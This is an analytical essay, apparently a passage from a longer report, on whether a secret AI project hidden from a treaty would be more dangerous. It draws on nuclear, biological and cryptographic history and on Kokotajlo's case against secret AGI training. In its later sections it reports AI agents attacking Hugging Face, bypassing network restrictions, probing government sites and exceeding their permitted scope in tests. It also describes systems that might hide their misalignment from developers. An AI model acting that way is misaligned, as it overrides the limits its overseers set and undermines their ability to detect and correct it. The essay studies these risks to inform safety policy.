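If L is 0, the leaders think a misaligned system would be no worse than discovery. They might hold this seemingly reckless view if they expected discovery to cost them their power. If L is 1, they think a misaligned system is as bad as an aligned one is good, and they accept half as much risk as when L is 0. The rest of the world might put L far higher, but the project's leaders choose when to stop.

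Inspectors would catch some of these projects during the wait, so the chance that a misaligned system goes into use is a little lower than the accepted risk. When L is 0, that chance is about 8% for a hazard of 1%, 27% for a hazard of 5% and 50% for a hazard of 10%.

The accepted risk depends on the ratio of h to k, so a smaller staff doesn't necessarily reduce it. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.2% per person per year, a staff of 200 creates a hazard of about 3.3% a month. With L at 0, the project would wait seven months and accept a risk of 25%. A staff of 20 would cut the hazard to a tenth. If they could still do safety work at the same speed, they would wait 27 months and accept a risk of only 3%. But if their safety work also slowed to a tenth of the speed, they would accept the same 25% risk and need almost six years to reach it.

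All of this assumes that the leaders know their own risk. Suppose they believe it starts at 25% when it is really 50%. With a hazard of 1%, they would stop after ten months, thinking the risk had fallen to 9% when it was still 18%. With a hazard of 5%, they would use the system at once. A project with few experts and no outside reviewers could easily make this mistake.

### How likely is discovery?

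Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a hidden AI project is to be discovered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret data centers may be difficult to detect. They prefer tracking chips, because few companies are involved in making them. They also expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a cheat who spreads training over many small sites. The draft treaty would have required states to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, so a cheat could have kept every site below that limit. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and his colleagues drafted the treaty, has now added a limit on the chips' memory. It calculates that this would force the cheat to use five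 times as many sites and nearly double the cost. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the network.

MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, but it gives no monthly figure and has an interest in showing that its own treaty could be enforced. If "highly unlikely" means a less than 10% chance of staying secret for a year, the hazard would be above 19% a month. With L at 0, the project in the table would then not wait at all. But most projects facing such a hazard would never have a system to use, so the treaty could prevent many attempts while making the few that survive more dangerous.

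The hazard may also change from month to month. Suppose inspectors are certain to find the project on a known date six months away. With L at 0, the project would spend all six months on safety work and accept a risk of 27%. If the inspectors came at random, once every six months on average, the same project would use its system immediately and accept a risk of 50%. Surprise visits are still better at catching projects that have nothing ready to use.

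### Iraq's crash program

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors made scheduled visits twice a year to Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, according to Thome (1992), a former agency official. Their checks included highly enriched uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors.

Iraq was also trying to enrich its own uranium in secret, but when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its plants were still far from producing enough for a bomb. Later that month, the leadership ordered scientists to take the reactor fuel and build a nuclear weapon within six months, according to Albright, who took part in the postwar inspections (*Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, 1997). Iraq hoped to have a bomb before anyone could stop it, and its officials told inspectors that they had planned to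 divert the fuel after the routine visit of November 1990 (Middle East Policy Council, *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*).

The timetable was tight. According to the chapter on the crash program reproduced on exportcontrols.info, Iraq planned to process one fuel element a day. At that rate, the 175 elements with highly enriched uranium would have taken almost six months. On a twice-yearly schedule, inspectors would have returned in about May 1991 and found fuel missing. The processing plant was not ready until mid-January, about four months before that inspection. It never ran, because the bombing campaign that began on January 17 destroyed it.

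Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb vary widely. Albright thought Iraq was several months behind and would have needed until at least the summer of 1991. According to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq's own scientists thought they could not have assembled a device before the end of 1992.

Iraq probably chose when to take the fuel based on the threat of discovery, but it hurried mainly because of the war. Pentagon sources told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the project was a response to the large military force gathering in the Gulf. A country in the same position with no inspectors to deceive would have hurried too.

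An earlier decision shows more clearly how a program might rush to avoid detection. In late 1988 Iraq began ordering equipment and materials for a factory to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, before it had a working prototype. Its engineers knew that the design would change and make some of the orders useless. But Iraq obtained many important items before other countries understood what it was doing and tightened their export controls. This haste wasted money, but there is no sign that it endangered anyone.

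The crash program also kept some precautions. The staff tested the processing plant without radioactive fuel and planned to begin with the fuel easiest to handle. They intended to turn the uranium into metal in batches of only about 250 grams, partly to reduce the danger of an accidental chain reaction. Small batches waste more uranium, and Albright thought this choice alone might have prevented Iraq from building a second bomb.

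Iraq may have kept this expensive precaution because an accident would have ruined uranium that it could not replace. A hurried AI project would have a similar reason to prevent crashes that spoil a training run. It would have less reason to keep looking for a fault that might appear only once the system was in use, because such a fault would delay the project only if it were found beforehand.

War created its own hazards. An inspector recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, that Iraqi staff moved used reactor fuel to water-filled pools on a farm during the bombing. Leaving the fuel at the Tuwaitha nuclear site might have been worse, so the move is not good evidence that secrecy made Iraq careless.

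### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory complex in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The wind carried them south over houses and factories, and at least 66 people died. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out the date and the source, but they could not find out what the complex had been doing or how the spores got out. They estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

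The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11. Local health officials then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But because the military had not told them what had happened, they also burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters warning people about sick animals. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that they might have saved more lives if they had known what they were dealing with.

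The dates suggest that an early warning could have saved lives. People most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and one person who died fell ill after 43 days. In Meselson and colleagues' list of cases, at least 41 of the 66 deaths came on April 12 or later. With a warning on April 2 or 3, doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone downwind before anybody was ill. About 7,000 people lived in the neighborhood that the spores crossed first, far fewer than officials later vaccinated. But the military may not have noticed the leak at once, and nobody can say how many people an early warning would have saved.

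Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat or other natural causes for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Admitting the leak would have drawn attention to the illegal weapons program, which the Soviet Union went on expanding for decades (Medical Xpress, 2016). In 1979 they could have called the leak an accident in vaccine research, which the biological weapons treaty allows, but other governments would probably have asked to see the laboratory. Officials at the complex later claimed they had been working on a vaccine, though they denied knowing of any leak.

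The official story also misled experts. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and gave a detailed account of 96 cases, most of them supposedly caused by eating infected meat. Meselson and three of his later co-authors heard the account and found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

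Local doctors told the investigators that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so they had to reconstruct the outbreak from autopsy notes, gravestones, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. Of the 66 patients whose daytime locations they could map, 60 had been within a strip about four kilometers long that ran south from the laboratory complex. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

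Five of the patients were army reservists who had attended classes inside the strip, starting on April 2. April 2 was the only day between the first class and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. Fifteen years after the accident, other laboratories still could not learn whether a broken filter, a careless worker or something else had caused it.

The Soviet military might have hidden the leak out of embarrassment even without a treaty. The false explanation of the accident at the Leningrad reactor, for example, came from a civilian plant that was not secret. But the treaty gave the state a further reason to keep quiet. The state behind a hidden AI project would have the same reason to keep quiet if its system copied itself onto other people's computers, and the owners would know what to look for only if the state told them.

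### Could a hidden project pause?

Known AI developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

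OpenAI paused model training again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent in training that got around network restrictions on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) connects the pause to earlier incidents instead. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

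The August pauses evidently did not fix everything, since another incident followed within weeks. But they do show that a known developer can stop without ruining itself. On September 29, a few days after the second pause became public, Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described OpenAI's fundraising plans. Investors had not yet agreed to that valuation, but the company apparently did not expect the pause to deter them.

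A hidden project could stop even more easily in some respects. It would not have to announce the pause, explain it to investors or disappoint customers. Its idle chips would use less power, which might make them harder to find. But its staff could still talk, and a foreign intelligence agency could still be looking. At a 5% monthly risk of discovery, the chance of being discovered would be about 2% during a two-week pause and about 26% during a six-month pause. A covert project could therefore risk a short pause to fix a known fault, but would find it much harder to stop for as long as an unfamiliar problem might take to solve.

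The project would also lose more by stopping after an accident if outsiders had noticed it. Suppose the hazard of discovery is 2% a month and an accident convinces the leaders that their risk from using the system is 40%. In the model, with L at 0, their best choice if nobody outside has noticed is to wait nearly nine months, until the risk falls to 17%. If the accident has raised the hazard to 10% a month, their best choice is to use the system at once, even though they have just learned how dangerous it is, because investigators may soon find them.

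Known developers can also ask their rivals to slow down with them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that this was necessary. Such talk may not slow development, but a hidden project could not take part in it.

### When hiding makes a project less hurried

Hiding can also reduce the pressure on a project, and a well-hidden project with no competition could be much more patient than an open company in a race. If losing the race is as bad as discovery, the waiting model can include rivals by replacing h with h + r, where r is the chance per month that a rival finishes first. With L at 0 and the table's other inputs, a known project with r at 5% would wait four months and accept a risk of 33%. A hidden project whose rivals had all obeyed a ban, and whose discovery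 hazard was only 1%, would wait 17 months and accept a risk of 9%.

This mostly shows the benefit of having no rivals. If the hidden project faced the same 5% chance of losing a race as the known one, its combined hazard would be 6%, and it would wait just under three months and accept a risk of 38%. Hiding makes the project less hurried only if it reduces the hazard from rivals by more than the discovery hazard it adds. If rivals who did not know about the project relaxed, and r fell from 5% to 3%, the combined hazard would be 4%. The project would then wait between five and six months and accept a risk of 29%.

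*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason this might happen. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. If µ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 1 if each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

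The danger depends on what the teams know about one another. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leading team neglects safety whenever the other is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk, but they seldom win.

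Keeping capabilities secret does not always reduce the risk, even in this model. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if capabilities are public. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, but a project that tests its own system will usually have some idea of how capable it is.

The model also assumes that all teams have the same kind of information. A hidden project could read its rivals' published results while they knew nothing about its own. The rivals would have no reason to hurry because of the hidden project, but the project would know when one of them was close behind. Its secrecy might make the rivals safer without making the project itself any safer.

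The rivals would also have to suspect nothing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. If other countries heard rumors of a hidden project but could not tell how advanced it was, they might assume the worst and restart their own. The hidden project would then face a race as well as the threat of discovery.

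## Secret programs with good safety records

Some secret programs have been safer than open ones. The US Navy has run submarine reactors for about 70 years without reporting a reactor accident, although much of their design is classified. The Manhattan Project had fewer injuries per hour worked than private industry. In the 1970s, experts working in secret protected a cipher against an attack that academics did not publish until 1990. By contrast, NASA, which works largely in public, lost two space shuttles.

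There may be more cases like these than anyone knows, because people investigate secret programs mostly after something goes wrong. The Sverdlovsk laboratory became famous when its anthrax escaped, and a laboratory that had run for decades without hurting anyone would have attracted little attention. Secrecy alone does not make a program unsafe. Whether a hidden AI project could do as well depends on how the safe programs avoided accidents.

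### Injuries on the Manhattan Project

From January 1943 to June 1945, 62 people died and 3,879 suffered disabling injuries while working on the Manhattan Project outside Los Alamos. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that built the plants, put its injury rates at 62% below those of private industry. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014), the National Safety Council gave the project an award for this record in December 1945.

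The average conceals a large difference between building the plants and running them. These are the District's figures for 1944:

| Type of work | Organization | Disabling injuries per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Manhattan District | 6.50 | 0.14 |
| Construction | Army Corps of Engineers | 10.51 | 0.33 |
| Construction | Private firms (Department of Labor) | 27.70 | 0.44 |
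| Plant operation | Manhattan District | 8.09 | 0.03 |
| Plant operation | Army Ordnance Department | 6.50 | 0.06 |
| Plant operation | Chemical industry | 10.24 | 0.08 |

The project's builders had a far better safety record than private construction firms. The injury rate at its plants was only about a fifth lower than the chemical industry's and was higher than the Ordnance Department's, although fewer of the plants' workers died. Construction accounted for 63% of the hours worked and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 54 of the 62 deaths.

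Builders already knew how people got hurt on construction sites, and the Corps of Engineers had a manual for preventing such injuries. Electrical hazards were familiar too. Some workers at Oak Ridge had to enter tanks that contained high-voltage parts, and the latest tanks had five separate safeguards. One was a switch whose key also opened the tank, and nobody could remove the key without turning off the current.

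The District acknowledged that secrecy had removed some of the usual pressures to prevent accidents. It refused to admit most state labor inspectors and insurers, and it could not widely share solutions to special problems. It made up for this with its own inspections and with frequent visits by safety staff, who shared classified information with sites that needed it. The government's safety staff peaked at 72, and the whole safety program cost about $2.8 million, or a dollar per employee per month. A covert project can therefore replace outside inspectors fairly cheaply when it understands the hazards.

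Secrecy did not produce the good record, though. The Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, was publicly known and also had a good safety record. Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record* (1952) reports that the commission had 3.67 injuries per million hours in 1951, compared with 9.30 for American industry in 1950.

The injury figures are much less informative about the new hazards. The District's medical program was responsible for radiation, and the District's safety staff had only a secondary role. An injury counted if it killed or permanently disabled a worker, or kept the worker away the next day, so the figures would have missed a cancer that appeared 20 years later. Stafford Warren, the medical chief, thought that "normal industrial practices were good enough" and wanted special standards only where radiation caused prompt, obvious harm. The National Museum of Nuclear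 Science & History concludes that the project did too little about long-term exposure.

Secrecy may have made this worse. In a reader comment on *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015), Emily Strasser quoted a July 1945 project memo about exposed workers. Its writers called moving these workers to other jobs "vital" to their health, but feared that doing so would make the rest suspicious and that knowing the danger would discourage workers.

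Wellerstein also lists 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos up to September 1946. Most involved vehicles, building work or recreation, but two physicists died in criticality accidents with the same plutonium core. Harry Daghlian received his fatal dose in August 1945, and Louis Slotin died in May 1946, months after the war ended. The laboratory suspended such experiments and worked out new safety guidelines only after the second death.

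Deaths from nuclear causes hardly affect a nuclear program's overall statistics. *AEC health and safety during first 32 years*, a review that begins with the Manhattan Project, counts 321 deaths, of which 184 occurred in construction and six had nuclear causes. A program could therefore have an excellent injury rate and still be careless about the hazard specific to its work.

### Naval reactors

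The Navy's reactors are better evidence, because their record concerns the unusual hazard itself. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* puts the program's total at 273 reactors and more than 7,700 combined years of reactor operation. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which runs the reactors, says it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

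A record of 7,700 reactor-years without an accident makes a high accident rate very unlikely, but it is consistent with a program that is only fairly safe as well as one that is extremely safe. If accidents happened at random once every 2,600 reactor-years on average, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of such a record. At one every 5,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 21%.

One headquarters is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. Its engineers make all major technical decisions and set the standards, and its representatives work full-time at the shipyards and laboratories. The headquarters is also small. According to a transcript kept by the Department of Energy, an official told a 2003 meeting that it had 380 people, about half of them technical staff, with few levels between them and the admiral in charge. A warning passes through fewer levels in such an organization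 than it did between the two Soviet ministries responsible for Chernobyl's reactors.

Operators must follow written procedures word for word, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than 33 years, insisted that they also know the reason for each action. They spend 24 weeks studying subjects such as reactor physics and another 24 training on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. The program teaches its operators about the hazards, the opposite of what the colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted, while still keeping its designs secret from outsiders.

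The Naval Reactors program also tries to learn from small failures. According to an alumni group, the Naval Reactors Historical Association, later director Admiral Frank Bowman stressed constant audits in his 2003 testimony to Congress, along with treating near-misses as chances to learn rather than to assign blame. Soviet and Iraqi weapons scientists had good reason to hide their failures because they faced harsh punishment for them.

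The submarines were not always safe, even without a reactor accident. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) describes the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968. All 129 people aboard *Thresher* died. Investigators thought that a burst pipe had probably flooded its engine room and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The reactor's protective shutdown may have worked as designed and contributed to the sinking.

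After *Thresher* sank, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface. By 2003 the Navy had not lost a certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem, according to SpaceNews. An investigator of the *Columbia* shuttle disaster praised the Navy at a 2003 meeting (transcript kept by the Department of Energy) for requiring engineers separate from the program to approve any departure from the specifications. Managers under pressure therefore could not waive a rule on their own. NASA, a largely public agency, was already looking to the partly secret Navy for safety lessons, having started studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, six months before *Columbia* broke up (NASA 2003).

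### Checking the Navy from outside

Most of the evidence for the reactors' safety comes from the program itself, but outsiders can check some of it. Mueller and colleagues, who work for the program, report that none of 1,306 samples of harbor sediment taken in 2025 contained detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance the reactors could be expected to leave in the water. A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from each harbor at least once a year. States can monitor the harbors themselves, and their results have agreed with the Navy's. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed the harbors too, although its latest reports date from 2005.

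These tests work without revealing how a reactor is built. They would detect a leak into a harbor, but they can't measure how often an operator at sea came close to a serious mistake.

The chairman of a congressional subcommittee asked GAO to review the program's two laboratories and seven small land-based reactors because of allegations of unsafe practices and what GAO called "historically limited external oversight". *Nuclear Health and Safety* (GAO, 1991) reported no evidence of unsafe radiological operations and no worker exposed above the annual limit. GAO had been harsh about Savannah River, so its approval carries some weight, but it did not review the reactors at sea.

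The Navy also had a reason to invite checks. It recognized early that other countries would admit its ships only if they believed the reactors were safe, and the ships now visit more than 150 ports. A program that hides its existence lacks this incentive because it has no host countries to reassure.

### A safety board with clearances

Congress went further with the nuclear weapons plants. In 1988, after the failures at Savannah River, it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members and staff can hold the security clearances they need to examine secret work. The president appoints up to five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. The Board is independent of the Department of Energy, so its members do not answer to the people who have to produce the weapons.

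The Board can inspect plants, demand documents, summon witnesses and station its own staff at a site. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must accept or reject them publicly and explain any rejection. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also takes the matter to the president. GAO noted that by April 1990 the Board had already made recommendations on training Savannah River's operators and on applying the department's safety orders to the reactors there. GAO thought the Board's concerns could delay the reactors' restart.

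But the Board can't shut down a plant or fine a contractor, and the law excludes naval reactors from its authority. A decade after Congress created the Board, GAO still described the department as largely regulating its own nuclear safety "in the name of national security", in a summary reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. The Board also depends on the department for access. A 2018 department order narrowed this access, and Congress had to strengthen the Board's rights the following year.

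The Board has influence mainly because the Secretary has to answer it in public. A covert program could appoint five cleared experts and give them the same documents, but its managers could reject their advice without anyone else finding out. To have the same effect, a secret board would need more formal power than the Board has, probably including the power to stop work.

### Two calculations by small groups

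In 1942, the Manhattan Project's physicists had to judge a danger that nobody had seen before, when Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release energy, heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than it probably does, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have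 heated enough air to that temperature. Including another way for the air to lose energy widened the margin. More than a year after the first atomic test, they still called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Another secret group at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

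The fuel contained deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The other 60% was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The explosion supplied plenty of fast neutrons, so most of the lithium-7 became a source of fuel. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

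Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. The wind was partly responsible, but a smaller explosion would have spread less radioactive material.

The ignition calculation only had to show that the reaction could not sustain itself, so the physicists could exaggerate the danger and see whether the answer changed. But the Bravo designers needed an accurate estimate, which required them to include every important reaction. Exaggerating the danger is a good precaution when experts are unsure of a number. It may not help when they have left out something altogether, as the Bravo designers did.

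It is hard to say whether secrecy caused the mistake, because outside physicists might have thought of lithium-7 or might have shared the designers' assumption. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also compares the two calculations. He warns that one success and one failure do not imply a 50% chance that the atmosphere would have caught fire, but he does not consider such a record reliable enough when the future of humanity is at stake.

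### A cipher with a hidden strength

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect computer data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and secures government communications, had reviewed the design. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each using eight tables to replace groups of bits with others. The government published the tables without fully explaining how the designers had chosen them, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

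In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses patterns in the results to work out the key. The attack broke several ciphers easily, but it was impractical against the full DES because it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. IBM kept this quiet after discussions with the NSA, because the same attack would have worked against many other ciphers. A small secret group understood the danger 16 years before academics described it and protected the public against it.

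This is probably the best example of secret experts recognizing an unfamiliar danger, but they had unusual advantages. Few academics worked on ciphers in the early 1970s, so the NSA and its partners had a large share of the world's expertise. The cipher was also public, which let Biham and Shamir confirm that it was strong and let other outsiders look for weaknesses the designers had missed. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack that the designers had apparently not anticipated, and the tables resisted it less well.

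The NSA's interests also differed from those of the cipher's users, because it wanted to read other people's messages. Critics complained from the start that the 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed they were right by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Also, because IBM and the NSA had kept the attack secret, other designers could not guard against it. Biham and Shamir broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, among others.

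### What a hidden program could copy

Of these programs, only the Manhattan Project hid its existence. Its good safety record mostly concerns ordinary injuries, along with one correct calculation about an extraordinary danger. Other covert programs may have done well without anyone hearing of it, so the lack of examples proves little. But the lasting successes had time, repeated trials, someone who could stop the work, and reviewers independent of production. A hidden program could have some of these more easily than others.

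The naval program has had since 1948 to train people and correct mistakes. Even the Manhattan Project improved with practice. Its construction injury rate fell from 8.43 per million hours in 1943 to 5.31 in the first half of 1945. A covert program can also last, as the Soviet biological program did, but its managers can't count on that. With a discovery hazard of 1% a month, a program would have about a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 5% a month, the chance would be about one in 400. Managers who expect to have only two or three years have little reason to start a training program that takes ten years to show results.

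A hidden laboratory can run small trials, such as testing a valve or repeating a calculation, a thousand times without anyone outside noticing. Full-scale trials are harder to hide, and nobody could have hidden the 15-megaton explosion that revealed the mistake about lithium-7. If a bomb had been able to ignite the atmosphere, no program could have learned this from a test, because nobody would have survived it.

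A leader can grant the authority to stop work with a signed order, but protecting the person who uses it is harder. The law gives the director of the naval program an eight-year term, and Congress would notice if the president removed an admiral who had refused to let a ship sail. In a covert program, the leaders could replace a stubborn safety chief without explaining themselves to anyone, and the threat of discovery would make them more tempted to do so.

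A hidden program could also bring in reviewers from outside its chain of production. At the leak rate assumed earlier, ten of them would add only about a 2% chance of exposure per year, a small risk compared with the benefit of finding a serious fault. They could report directly to the head of government, though SUBSAFE shows that such reviewers can belong to the same organization. But they would probably hear about fewer problems than reviewers of a known program. The 1991 review of the naval program began with allegations that reached Congress. An employee of a covert program who thought its reviewers were ignoring a danger could not complain to anyone else without revealing that the program existed.

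## Does the argument carry over to a hidden AI project?

The argument that hiding an AI project makes it more dangerous has four premises:

1. Finding misalignment takes many capable and independent people.
2. Concealment removes most of them.
3. Nothing inside the project replaces them.
4. If people miss some failures at first, they cannot correct them later.

If all four are true, a hidden project is more likely than an equivalent known one to end up with a misaligned system that nobody can correct. The argument also depends on a hidden project being able to build a system capable enough to be dangerous.

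### A few dozen people

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, made a version of this argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would build one before the end of the decade and keep it secret for some months. He guessed that companies already took about three to nine months to announce a new capability. He expected them to wait longer once their systems could speed up their own research, because they would fear public alarm, competitors and officials who might shut them down.

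Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for aligning the newest systems and for judging whether the alignment had worked. A similarly small group of company leaders and people from the executive branch would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House early, because a president who already knew about the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

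He gives examples of what these people would have to decide. Researchers might propose rebuilding the system so that people could follow its thoughts, which would take a lot of time and money and might not work. The people deciding would be tempted to reply that the system probably wasn't thinking anything terrible anyway.

Kokotajlo divides alignment failures according to whether the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If it doesn't, developers can find the fault and try again. But once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single failure that it hides and stops them from fixing could be catastrophic. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few such failures.

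He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and checking the arguments for their safety. He wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, without publishing the weights. Companies would also publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission.

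Kokotajlo does not explain how he arrived at a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the earlier review model can be used to estimate what such an increase could achieve. It would turn 40 reviewers into 400 to 40,000. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 400 will almost certainly find it, and more reviewers add almost nothing. If the flaw is obscure and each has only a 0.1% chance, 40 reviewers miss it 96% of the time, 400 miss it 67% of the time and 4,000 miss it 2% of the time. Very large numbers of reviewers are therefore useful mainly for obscure flaws, and only if the outsiders do not share the insiders' blind spot.

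Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would make rivals race harder, and one of them would win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind when he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out about a secret project even if the American public did not, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. He had also become more worried that a small group might use AI to seize power. He says he is not confident in these views.

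Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* were not convinced. One argued that so much disclosure would show competitors which research to pursue, help them attract investment and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so secrecy may hold domestic rivals back. Another replied that one should consider what happens when every company has to disclose, including whether a leader with distant rivals would spend more on safety.

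The critic also worried about misuse, noting that AI companies do not give academics versions of their models that never refuse a request. The reply was that companies could monitor the researchers. The critic accepted that this could work well, especially if people checked about 0.1% of the transcripts. They still disagreed about competitors, which depends on how much the disclosures would speed competitors up.

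Kokotajlo writes about an American company that cooperates with the White House, not a state breaking a treaty. His description of a few people judging the system and a few others deciding what to do would fit both. His case for openness fits the state less well, because he assumes that foreign rivals are already racing and will learn the secret anyway. If a treaty had stopped them, announcing the project could restart the race or bring sanctions. The company could also invite ten thousand researchers by giving up some of its lead, but the state would have to admit the violation first.

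### What a small group can learn from tests

Engineers can often calculate how a reactor will behave. At Savannah River, one physicist with the right knowledge soon explained most of the missing reactivity. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts which goals a system will acquire from its training. Kokotajlo points out that even SpaceX, which can simulate its rockets using well-understood physics, kept losing Starships at launch. With less theory, developers have to find more of the faults by looking for them, which is a reason to want many people with different ideas about where to look.

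On the other hand, software is much faster to test. The Navy needed about 70 years to accumulate 7,700 reactor-years of experience. A hidden project could put a model through 30,000 simulated tasks, and a fault that occurs in one task in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The staff could then change the training and run the tasks again.

OpenAI did something similar after its agents attacked Hugging Face, writing a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did this 48% of the time, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A hidden project could write such a test as easily as a known project could.

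But an outside test ranked the two models in the opposite order. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a version of Astra with some safeguards off attacked simulated targets outside its assignment more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. A project that had only OpenAI's test would have concluded that its newer model was clearly safer.

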